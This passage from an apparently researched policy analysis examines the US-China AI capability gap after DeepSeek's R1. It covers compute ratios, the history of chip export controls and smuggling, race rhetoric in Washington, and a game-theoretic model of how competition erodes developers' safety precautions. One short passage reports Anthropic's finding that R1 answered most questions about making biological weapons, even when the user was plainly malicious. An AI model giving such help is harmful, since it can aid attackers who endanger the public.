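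The most recent estimates still differ. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A week later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to match a closed American model, but was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on another index. The gap seems to be between three and nine months, smallest on public coding tests and largest on cyberattacks and unfamiliar problems.

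Some of the apparent narrowing may come from faster American progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would have equaled about seven months. When the frontier moves faster, the same gap in ability equals fewer months, so the leader can pause for less time before the follower catches up, even if the gap in ability hasn't shrunk.

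The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers would probably slow down when the leaders stopped releasing models, and the L − P calculation is too pessimistic about pausing. They could still catch up, but would find it harder to pull ahead.

### The gap in compute

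The American lead over China in AI looks much larger when measured in chips than in months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought during the 2026 debate about slowing frontier development, puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at about 9 to 1. Parrack considers compute the real American advantage because the country can use it to rebuild a capability lead it has given up for safety.

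The compute ratio between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, so he estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. An American company could therefore give up some speed, use the spare chips for safety and security work, and still keep pace with its Chinese rival.

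His national calculation gives China 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If China puts half a unit into research and one American developer matches it, China has 0.5 units left for running AI systems and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each spend half a unit on research instead of just one, the ratio falls to 15. That is still a huge advantage, so the argument depends much less on the exact figures than on whether the chips stay where they are.

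Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, copy secret methods or distil American models. A large stock of chips would not prevent this, though it would let the United States run far more copies of any model both countries had. The compute lead also depends on export controls. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies owned, and he expected the controls to widen the gap. Parrack's estimate of 3.5 is a little higher, but both numbers are too rough to show a trend.

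### The four questions for the US lead

Opinion about the US lead changed within weeks of R1's release, and the lead itself recovered within the six-month window. On 20 July 2025, DeepSeek's best model still scored below o1, which was then seven months old.

DeepSeek clearly influenced the debate, since Lintz, Amodei and Allen all wrote about it by name. But R1 explains the timing of their revisions better than the content. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese developers had been less than two years behind since at least 2023, and V3 had been public for a month. This layer had largely failed before R1 drew attention to the problem on 20 January, because the United States did not have the long lead that some plans required.

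Estimates of the American lead stayed low. By the spring of 2026, according to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers were taking comfort in a gap of six to 12 months, and Kimi K3 then suggested that the gap was even smaller. A six-month pause would use up at least half of a six-to-12-month lead, and possibly all of it. Anyone who still wants to use an American lead to gain time for safety now has to rely mainly on the country's advantage in chips.

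## Export controls on AI chips

The American advantage in chips depends partly on export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has rewritten several times since 2022. Supporters and opponents of these controls drew opposite conclusions from R1.

### How the controls work

Developers train frontier models on thousands of connected, specialised chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore argued in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it could limit who builds such models by limiting who can assemble large clusters. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas or software because they are physical goods with few suppliers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chips at about 90%.

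A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China must apply for a licence, which the Bureau normally presumes it will refuse. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology. In 2022 the Bureau gave military reasons for the controls, saying it wanted to stop China from using AI to model weapons, plan operations and run surveillance. Anyone who supports the controls because they allow more time for AI safety work is relying on a policy that officials adopted for other reasons.

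There were three main rounds before R1:

- **October 2022:** The Bureau restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first round. It also covered more countries. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023, and from that date Chinese companies needed a licence even for their offices abroad, as the Bureau later spelled out in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
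- **January 2025:** The diffusion rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. In the same week the Bureau published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, so that Chinese designers could not simply have AI chips made abroad.

The first round of controls left a large loophole. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better one that complied. They did not know how easily Nvidia could alter a finished chip. Nvidia builds small electrical fuses into its chips to switch off faulty parts. It blew some of these fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's connections to below the limit, left the processing power unchanged, and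 sold the result as the A800. The H800, a slowed version of the H100, needed only minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. The Bureau had introduced the 2022 rules quickly because it feared that a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile chips, but the gap in those rules gave them a year to do so. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips that few people use for AI.

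### The chips DeepSeek reportedly had

CSIS considers it plausible that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as the company reported, because many of its engineering methods suit chips with slow connections. DeepSeek's other chip holdings are less certain. CSIS gives the following breakdown of SemiAnalysis's estimate, which may include chips DeepSeek had ordered but not yet received.

| Chip | Reported number | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
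|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 (much less processing power, but good at running finished models) | 30,000 | Without a licence until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not at all before R1 |

Amodei wrote that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls. DeepSeek had good reason to hide any H100s, so its silence about them is weak evidence of whether it had any.

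Amodei took the mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. H100s made up a fifth of the 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H800, H20 and H100). But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing power, so the H100s would have supplied around 40% of the total processing power. If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, smuggled chips contributed more to DeepSeek's computing power than their share of the chips.

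### Two readings of R1

RUSI's *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, a commentary by Tobias Feakin for a British defence think tank, makes much of the case that the controls had failed. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, supplied the claim that they had spurred Chinese innovation. Together the argument runs:

1. The United States relied on denying China the computing power it needed for advanced AI.
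2. DeepSeek built a model close to the frontier anyway.
3. It did so with relatively little computing power, so the best chips no longer decide who leads.
4. The shortage pushed Chinese engineers toward more efficient methods, so the controls helped the companies they were meant to hold back.

Amodei, CSIS and two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, defended the controls. Their case also has four premises, though not all of them used every one:

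1. DeepSeek bought most of its chips while they were legal, so R1 was a test of the old rules.
2. Better methods make each chip more useful, which helps whoever has the most chips.
3. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had named chip bans as his company's main problem.
4. The most powerful models will need millions of chips, and smugglers can't supply that many.

### Had the controls begun to work?

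In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, written the day after the crash, Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) said that the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023. That is a good answer to anyone who took R1 as proof that the rules then in force didn't work. CSIS went further and blamed the flawed 2022 rules for much of DeepSeek's success. Supporters and critics of the controls could therefore agree that the first round had largely failed, but they disagreed about whether a better version could succeed.

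Sheehan and Winter-Levy also thought the gap might widen again, because American companies were starting to install a new generation of Nvidia chips that China could not legally buy. By late 2026 it had not clearly widened. Estimates then ranged from three to nine months, compared with Amodei's estimate of seven to 10 months for V3. Defenders of the controls can point to remaining loopholes, including smuggling and renting chips abroad. They may be right, but nobody can properly test the controls while every disappointing result is treated as evidence of another loophole.

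The two researchers thought R1 had damaged the hope that export controls could stop China from training any highly capable model. They thought the controls might still slow China's efforts to deploy AI across its economy and armed forces, because that takes far more chips than training one good model.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Because of the chip rules, DeepSeek had to design V3's training around the H800's slow connections. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese companies put efficiency at the centre of their research "largely out of necessity". Sheehan also thought the controls were probably one reason for DeepSeek's efficiency.

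The export controls did not necessarily help DeepSeek. CSIS points out that every leading AI company works on efficiency because it saves money, and that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was already preoccupied with it before the controls existed. Amodei did not think the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, and V3's cost was not far from the existing trend. With unlimited H100s instead of H800s, the same engineers would have had less reason to work around slow connections between chips, but they could have run more experiments and trained larger models.

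Chan makes a stronger case that the controls backfired, based on Chinese chipmaking rather than DeepSeek. The controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000. Their chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in volume because they cannot buy the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines. Chan concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

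### What better methods do to the value of a chip

If American developers have nine times as many chips as Chinese ones, and everyone learns a method that doubles what each chip can do, the ratio is still nine to one and both sides can train better models. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. RUSI inferred the end of "chip supremacy" from DeepSeek's efficiency, but that would follow only if DeepSeek could keep its methods to itself or if extra computing power stopped being useful, and neither was true in 2025.

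But better methods also mean that a country with few chips can eventually do what once required many. If the leader has R times as many chips, and methods improve by a factor of g each year, the follower can match the leader's present model after

t = ln R ÷ ln g

years. CSIS cites an estimate from Epoch AI that better methods alone cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. With that figure, a threefold advantage in chips is worth one year and a ninefold advantage two years. To gain a third year, the leader would need 27 times as many chips. Chip controls can delay a given capability but cannot prevent it indefinitely, and each additional year costs more than the last.

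This calculation leaves out growth in the follower's own supply, as well as theft and copying. It fits the estimates from January 2025 quite well, since the two- to threefold advantage over DeepSeek that Amodei guessed at would give a lead of about eight to 12 months. The fit is poor for late 2026, because Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading companies should have given a lead of nearly 14 months, longer than any recent estimate of the gap. Either Chinese developers have more computing power than the ratio suggests, or they gain a lot from learning what others have already done.

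### The chief executive's complaint

Liang said in July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Given the timing, he was not trying to explain away the company's success or influence the debate that followed. CSIS also quotes him as saying that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

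Amodei was on the same side of the argument as those who quoted Liang, but he wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. Both could be right if DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 but too few for the experiments and users that would come next. After the app became popular, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. No public evidence settles the question, but a shortage would explain both.

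Chinese companies also have less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan noted, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The controls are only part of the reason for the industry's shortage, though Liang may have been right about DeepSeek, which had a rich hedge fund behind it.

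### From thousands of chips to millions

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought the controls had never been meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He believed smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be difficult even to move.

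The early evidence on smuggling fits his distinction. CSIS found no public sign of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese buyers could still get the A800 and H800 legally. By early 2024, the trade in smuggled H100s was large. Journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks that year, and each network provided evidence of Chinese deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million. Amodei valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the networks could have moved around 40,000 chips, or fewer if buyers paid extra for smuggled goods.

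Inspections did not always help, because some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines before the inspectors came. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2% by shipping address. This difference raised suspicions, but it can also arise when a multinational company pays in one country and takes delivery in another.

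Chinese developers also have two ways to get computing power without smuggling, which weakens Amodei's premise. They can rent chips in foreign data centres, or they can buy Chinese chips, which Amodei did not expect to compete with American ones any time soon. If Huawei and Cambricon meet their 2026 targets, they will make a combined 1.25 million AI chips that year, though these chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's.

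### Chip policy from R1 to the H200

DeepSeek became part of the debate over the next restriction within days of the crash. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said at his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and that this had to end. The same week, the leaders of the House committee on China named DeepSeek in a request that the White House consider restricting the H20.

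On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That explanation did not mention DeepSeek, but the secretary in charge and prominent members of Congress had already connected the H20 to DeepSeek. The licence requirement is the clearest case of R1 influencing a chip control.

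In May the Bureau announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied countries at the time. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia had opposed the rule when the Bureau announced it, a week before R1. The Bureau said the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly governments, and did not cite DeepSeek as a reason for the withdrawal. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules and promised guidance on the use of American chips to train Chinese models, so the withdrawal was not a general retreat from controls on China.

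The H20 restriction lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trade, revenue and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips were much more prominent in the reversal than DeepSeek's efficiency, which was not the official reason for it.

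On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better than any chip DeepSeek reportedly had. Sheehan and Winter-Levy had not expected the Trump administration to respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy more advanced American chips.

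The Bureau put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with a review of each application. An exporter must show that its sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. These conditions address CSIS's argument for the controls that, while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one that a customer elsewhere doesn't get.

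Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, the cap would allow 500,000 in China, ten times DeepSeek's reported Hopper fleet. The Bureau could still refuse individual applications, but the cap alone would not limit China to tens of thousands of chips. The Bureau said the change would protect American leadership in AI and did not cite DeepSeek as a reason. The president mentioned the government's share of the revenue in his own announcement.

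### Renting American computing power abroad

A Bureau rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the route by which Chinese companies could rent advanced chips. The Bureau explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that these companies could otherwise get around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. A chip's processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

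An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 had the same processing power per chip as H100s, so together they would have reached 2.7 times the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources as one system. A Chinese company could in principle stay below the limit by renting from many unconnected centres, although training one large model across them would be much harder.

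Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion to China likely. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if exporters file regular reports. The new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

The timing had little to do with DeepSeek. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

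But officials had been working toward such a rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which is unusual for a Bureau rule. The scandal probably had more effect on when the rule came out and who controlled it than on whether there would be one.

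The Information also reported that Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would buy about 350,000 chips at $20,000 each, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. The total is closer to the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide than to the $1 billion he thought would be easy to hide. The sales did come to light, as he would have expected, but only after they had taken place.

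### How large the compute gap could become

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares two possible US policies. One is to bargain with China and let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The other is to enforce the controls strictly, stop smuggling and unregulated rental, and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium estimated the ratio of the computing power that would be installed in the United States to the computing power Chinese firms could use.

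| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage in every column. It raises the 2030 ratio from five to 17 if China's factories do badly, but only from three to five if they do well.

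Chan argues that the controls themselves may encourage Chinese chipmaking, which complicates the comparison. If strict enforcement caused the rapid growth and bargaining would have prevented it, the ratio in 2030 would be five under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027, so it looks best to people who think the next few years will be decisive. Those who expect AI to develop over decades have more reason to worry that it could help create a competitor to Nvidia.

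Rhodium notes that many supporters of strict controls also want American companies to slow down for safety. These supporters argue that the United States can risk this only if China slows down too, so their plan depends on the chip controls. Rhodium expects a muddled compromise rather than either policy in full, as Trump weighs Chinese retaliation against pressure from competing advisers.

### Did R1 change the controls?

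In the six months after R1's release, the US government both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, abandoned the diffusion rule in May and promised H20 licences in July. The chip limits from October 2023 stayed in place throughout.

DeepSeek probably helped bring about the H20 restriction, since Lutnick and members of Congress had cited it. There is little sign that DeepSeek caused the other decisions. Nvidia was already fighting the diffusion rule before R1, and that rule never came back in full. Officials had other reasons for later reversing the H20 restriction, for the H200 sales and for the rental rule.

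R1 seems to have changed few minds about the controls. Amodei had called for tighter controls a few weeks before its release and considered them even more important afterwards. Even RUSI's commentary, which treated R1 as a defeat for American chip policy, suggested that the United States might need to restrict less advanced chips as well. People could cite DeepSeek's efficiency to argue for looser rules or its H800s and H20s to argue for tighter ones, so trade talks, revenue and the Megaspeed scandal influenced what the government did more than R1 did.

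## The framing of AI as a race with China

While officials argued over chips, many politicians and companies took R1 as proof that the United States was in a race it could lose. This framing discourages restraint between rival states, because a government that fears losing has a reason to treat caution as a handicap.

### Sputnik and the wake-up call

On the day of the crash, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* that Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, had compared R1 with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. For people who invest in American technology, that comparison is a reason to speed up. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published by Andreessen's own firm, recalled that the shock of Sputnik led to a crash programme, a moon landing and decades of American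 dominance in science.

Trump told House Republicans the same day that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Nolan (2025) reported that he also thought cheaper AI could be good for the United States. In a longer transcript in The Daily Wire's *Should Be a Wake-Up Call*, Trump wondered whether the reports about DeepSeek were true and mentioned that he had revoked Joe Biden's AI rules the week before. He revoked them on 20 January, before anyone in Washington was talking about R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, still cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke them.

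Yasir Atalan rejected the Sputnik comparison in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The Soviets built Sputnik largely without American help, he argued, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and research. AI competition also continues from one model to the next, so no single launch can settle it. Atalan still described the competition as a race, and he thought the next Chinese breakthrough might deserve the comparison unless the United States invested more and rethought its export controls.

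Some commentators thought the timing was deliberate. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, called the release an apparently calculated move to shake American confidence during Trump's first week in office. Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the release with those of three other companies. Neither offered direct evidence, and the Lunar New Year holiday gave Chinese companies an ordinary reason to finish their work in January.

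### Reactions in Congress

On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American investment in Chinese AI and American trade with China in AI technology and research. His press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek. The bill had no cosponsors or matching House bill at the time, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). Other members were more hesitant. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). He still wanted to keep China from getting the best American models.

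By April the hesitation had mostly gone, at least on the House committee on China. Its Republican chairman and senior Democrat jointly released the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which called the company a "profound threat" to national security. The committee concluded that:

- DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through a company with military links.
- DeepSeek altered its answers to suit Chinese propaganda.
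- DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to copy American models.
- DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were then under export restrictions.

The last finding is easy to misread, because DeepSeek could have bought most of those chips legally before the restrictions covered them. The committee opened its summary by citing an unnamed American AI executive, who put the US lead at about three months rather than the 18 that some in the industry claimed. It recommended tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise".

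The Independent reported that the chairman, John Moolenaar, opened a hearing in June by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre.

### Two companies, two lessons

In March 2025 AI companies sent the White House proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI, which submitted theirs a week apart, both cited R1 but drew largely different lessons from it.

Anthropic (2025) used R1 to argue for government testing. Its researchers had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was obviously malicious, although they did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security directly. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to check future models quickly, wherever they came from, and asked it to keep the US AI Safety Institute. It also asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20,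 which the government restricted a month later.

OpenAI (2025) argued that R1 mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition", because several American models were at least as good. It wrote that the US lead is "not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that states can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. In return, companies could choose to work with the government on testing.

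OpenAI also cited DeepSeek when it asked for a right to train on copyrighted work, and warned that the race would be "effectively over" without it. R1 was an odd example, since its gains in reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning and not from more text.

The two submissions show that someone who sees AI as a race with China can ask for more testing of dangerous models or for fewer rules on the companies that make them. But neither company suggested that the United States should respond to a smaller lead by seeking an agreement with China.

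The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote its opening claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and a later comparison with the space race. The White House promised to remove regulations that slowed AI down. The plan also included some safety work, such as model evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI policies. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules.

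### Race talk before R1

Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz was warning about ceding leadership in AI to China in the autumn of 2016. Transformer dates wider American alarm to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing made much the same argument in 2024.

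Even in January 2025, some of the strongest language came before the crash. The day after R1's release, Alexandr Wang, head of the AI data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". On 23 January, Trump signed the order that called for the Action Plan and made America's "global dominance" in AI official policy.

R1 could still have made race talk more common or more persuasive, but the available numbers are poor evidence of that. In a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical", but there is no matching figure from before R1 to show whether that share had risen. A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 does include a comparison with the previous year, but it concerns jobs. In that poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points. Transformer counted more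 than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission but gave no count for an earlier one.

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) comes closest to measuring the shock. The researchers searched posts on the social network for DeepSeek's name and found that mentions rose sharply and nearly simultaneously among AI-related and academic groups. The rise shows attention to DeepSeek, but not whether people believed in a race. None of these measures isolates DeepSeek's effect on the race framing. Better evidence would be a count of race language in Congress before and after 27 January, or price movements that day in a forecasting market on US-China competition.

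### How a narrower gap can lower safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to work out what a race does to precautions. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
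- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ, and the leader has chosen safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

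s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller. It always wins, but the follower's temptation limits how careful the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's level. When that is below 1, the follower's level must be exactly Δ lower, because otherwise the leader could take more precautions and still win.

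| Gap | Leader's safety (enmity 0.5) | Follower's safety (enmity 0.5) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.5) | Chance of disaster (enmity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

When enmity (how much each side dreads the other's success) is 0.5, narrowing the gap between the teams from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts both teams' safety by three quarters and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Doubling enmity lowers the leader's safety as much as halving the gap does. If news like R1 makes the gap look half as large and race talk doubles enmity, the leader's safety falls to a quarter of what it was.

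In the model, information can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. Learning a rival's capability can therefore reduce the risk on average, because a team that sees it is far ahead can take more precautions. But the risk rises when a team learns that its rival is close behind, which is what people heard in January 2025.

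### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertain knowledge of rivals, different levels of enmity between teams, and how the race unfolds step by step. The assumption of equal enmity matters a good deal for R1. The formula uses the gap between the first and second teams, and in January 2025 OpenAI's closest rivals included Google as well as DeepSeek. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. If so, R1 might hardly have changed the gap that determined how careful OpenAI could be. It could still have mattered if Americans minded losing to DeepSeek much more than losing to Google.

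The model also assumes that the race has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has none, because rivals copy advances so quickly that a lead is worth little and racing ahead can even help the follower. OpenAI's first release of o1 in September 2024 showed competitors that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. If first place brings only a brief advantage, a developer gains less by skimping on safety than the model assumes. The exception is AI that can improve itself, which Amodei thought could make a temporary lead durable. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such improvement would overcome limits on hardware and electricity. But the model still applies if the teams believe a decisive win is possible, as many people in Washington did.

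Its units are also arbitrary. A gap of 0.1 does not correspond to any number of months, so nobody can use it to calculate how much riskier R1 made the world.

### Does near-parity make agreement easier?

Rivals who are nearly level might be more willing to make a deal, since neither can be confident of winning. The model partly supports this. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity at 0.5, racing is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower. If both kept a promise of complete safety, the leader would still win, but the values would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. With a gap of 0.4, racing is already worth 0.8 and 0.4, so each would gain only a quarter as much from the same promise.

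But the gain from cheating also quadruples. A follower that is 0.4 behind gains only 0.1 by breaking the promise, because it must give up so much safety to win, while a follower that is 0.1 behind gains 0.4. This is consistent with both Aschenbrenner's fear that treaties would be unstable in a tight race and the hope that a tight race would make both sides want a treaty. The outcome depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

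So far near-parity has not produced a deal. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement, although Transformer noted press reports that the two governments were considering official talks. Opponents of a deal doubt that China would comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argued that China had a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations.

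### How China responded

Chinese media and technology executives celebrated. Adam Segal, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025), described strong national pride, with the state-run *China Daily* calling it "a historic moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT. But he found nobody claiming the competition was over, and people still worried about access to chips.

Official plans since then have mostly treated AI as a tool for the economy. Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which it would probably need to do for a serious state-led attempt to build such systems. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba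 have said they want to build human-level AI, but there is far less money behind that goal in China than in the United States.

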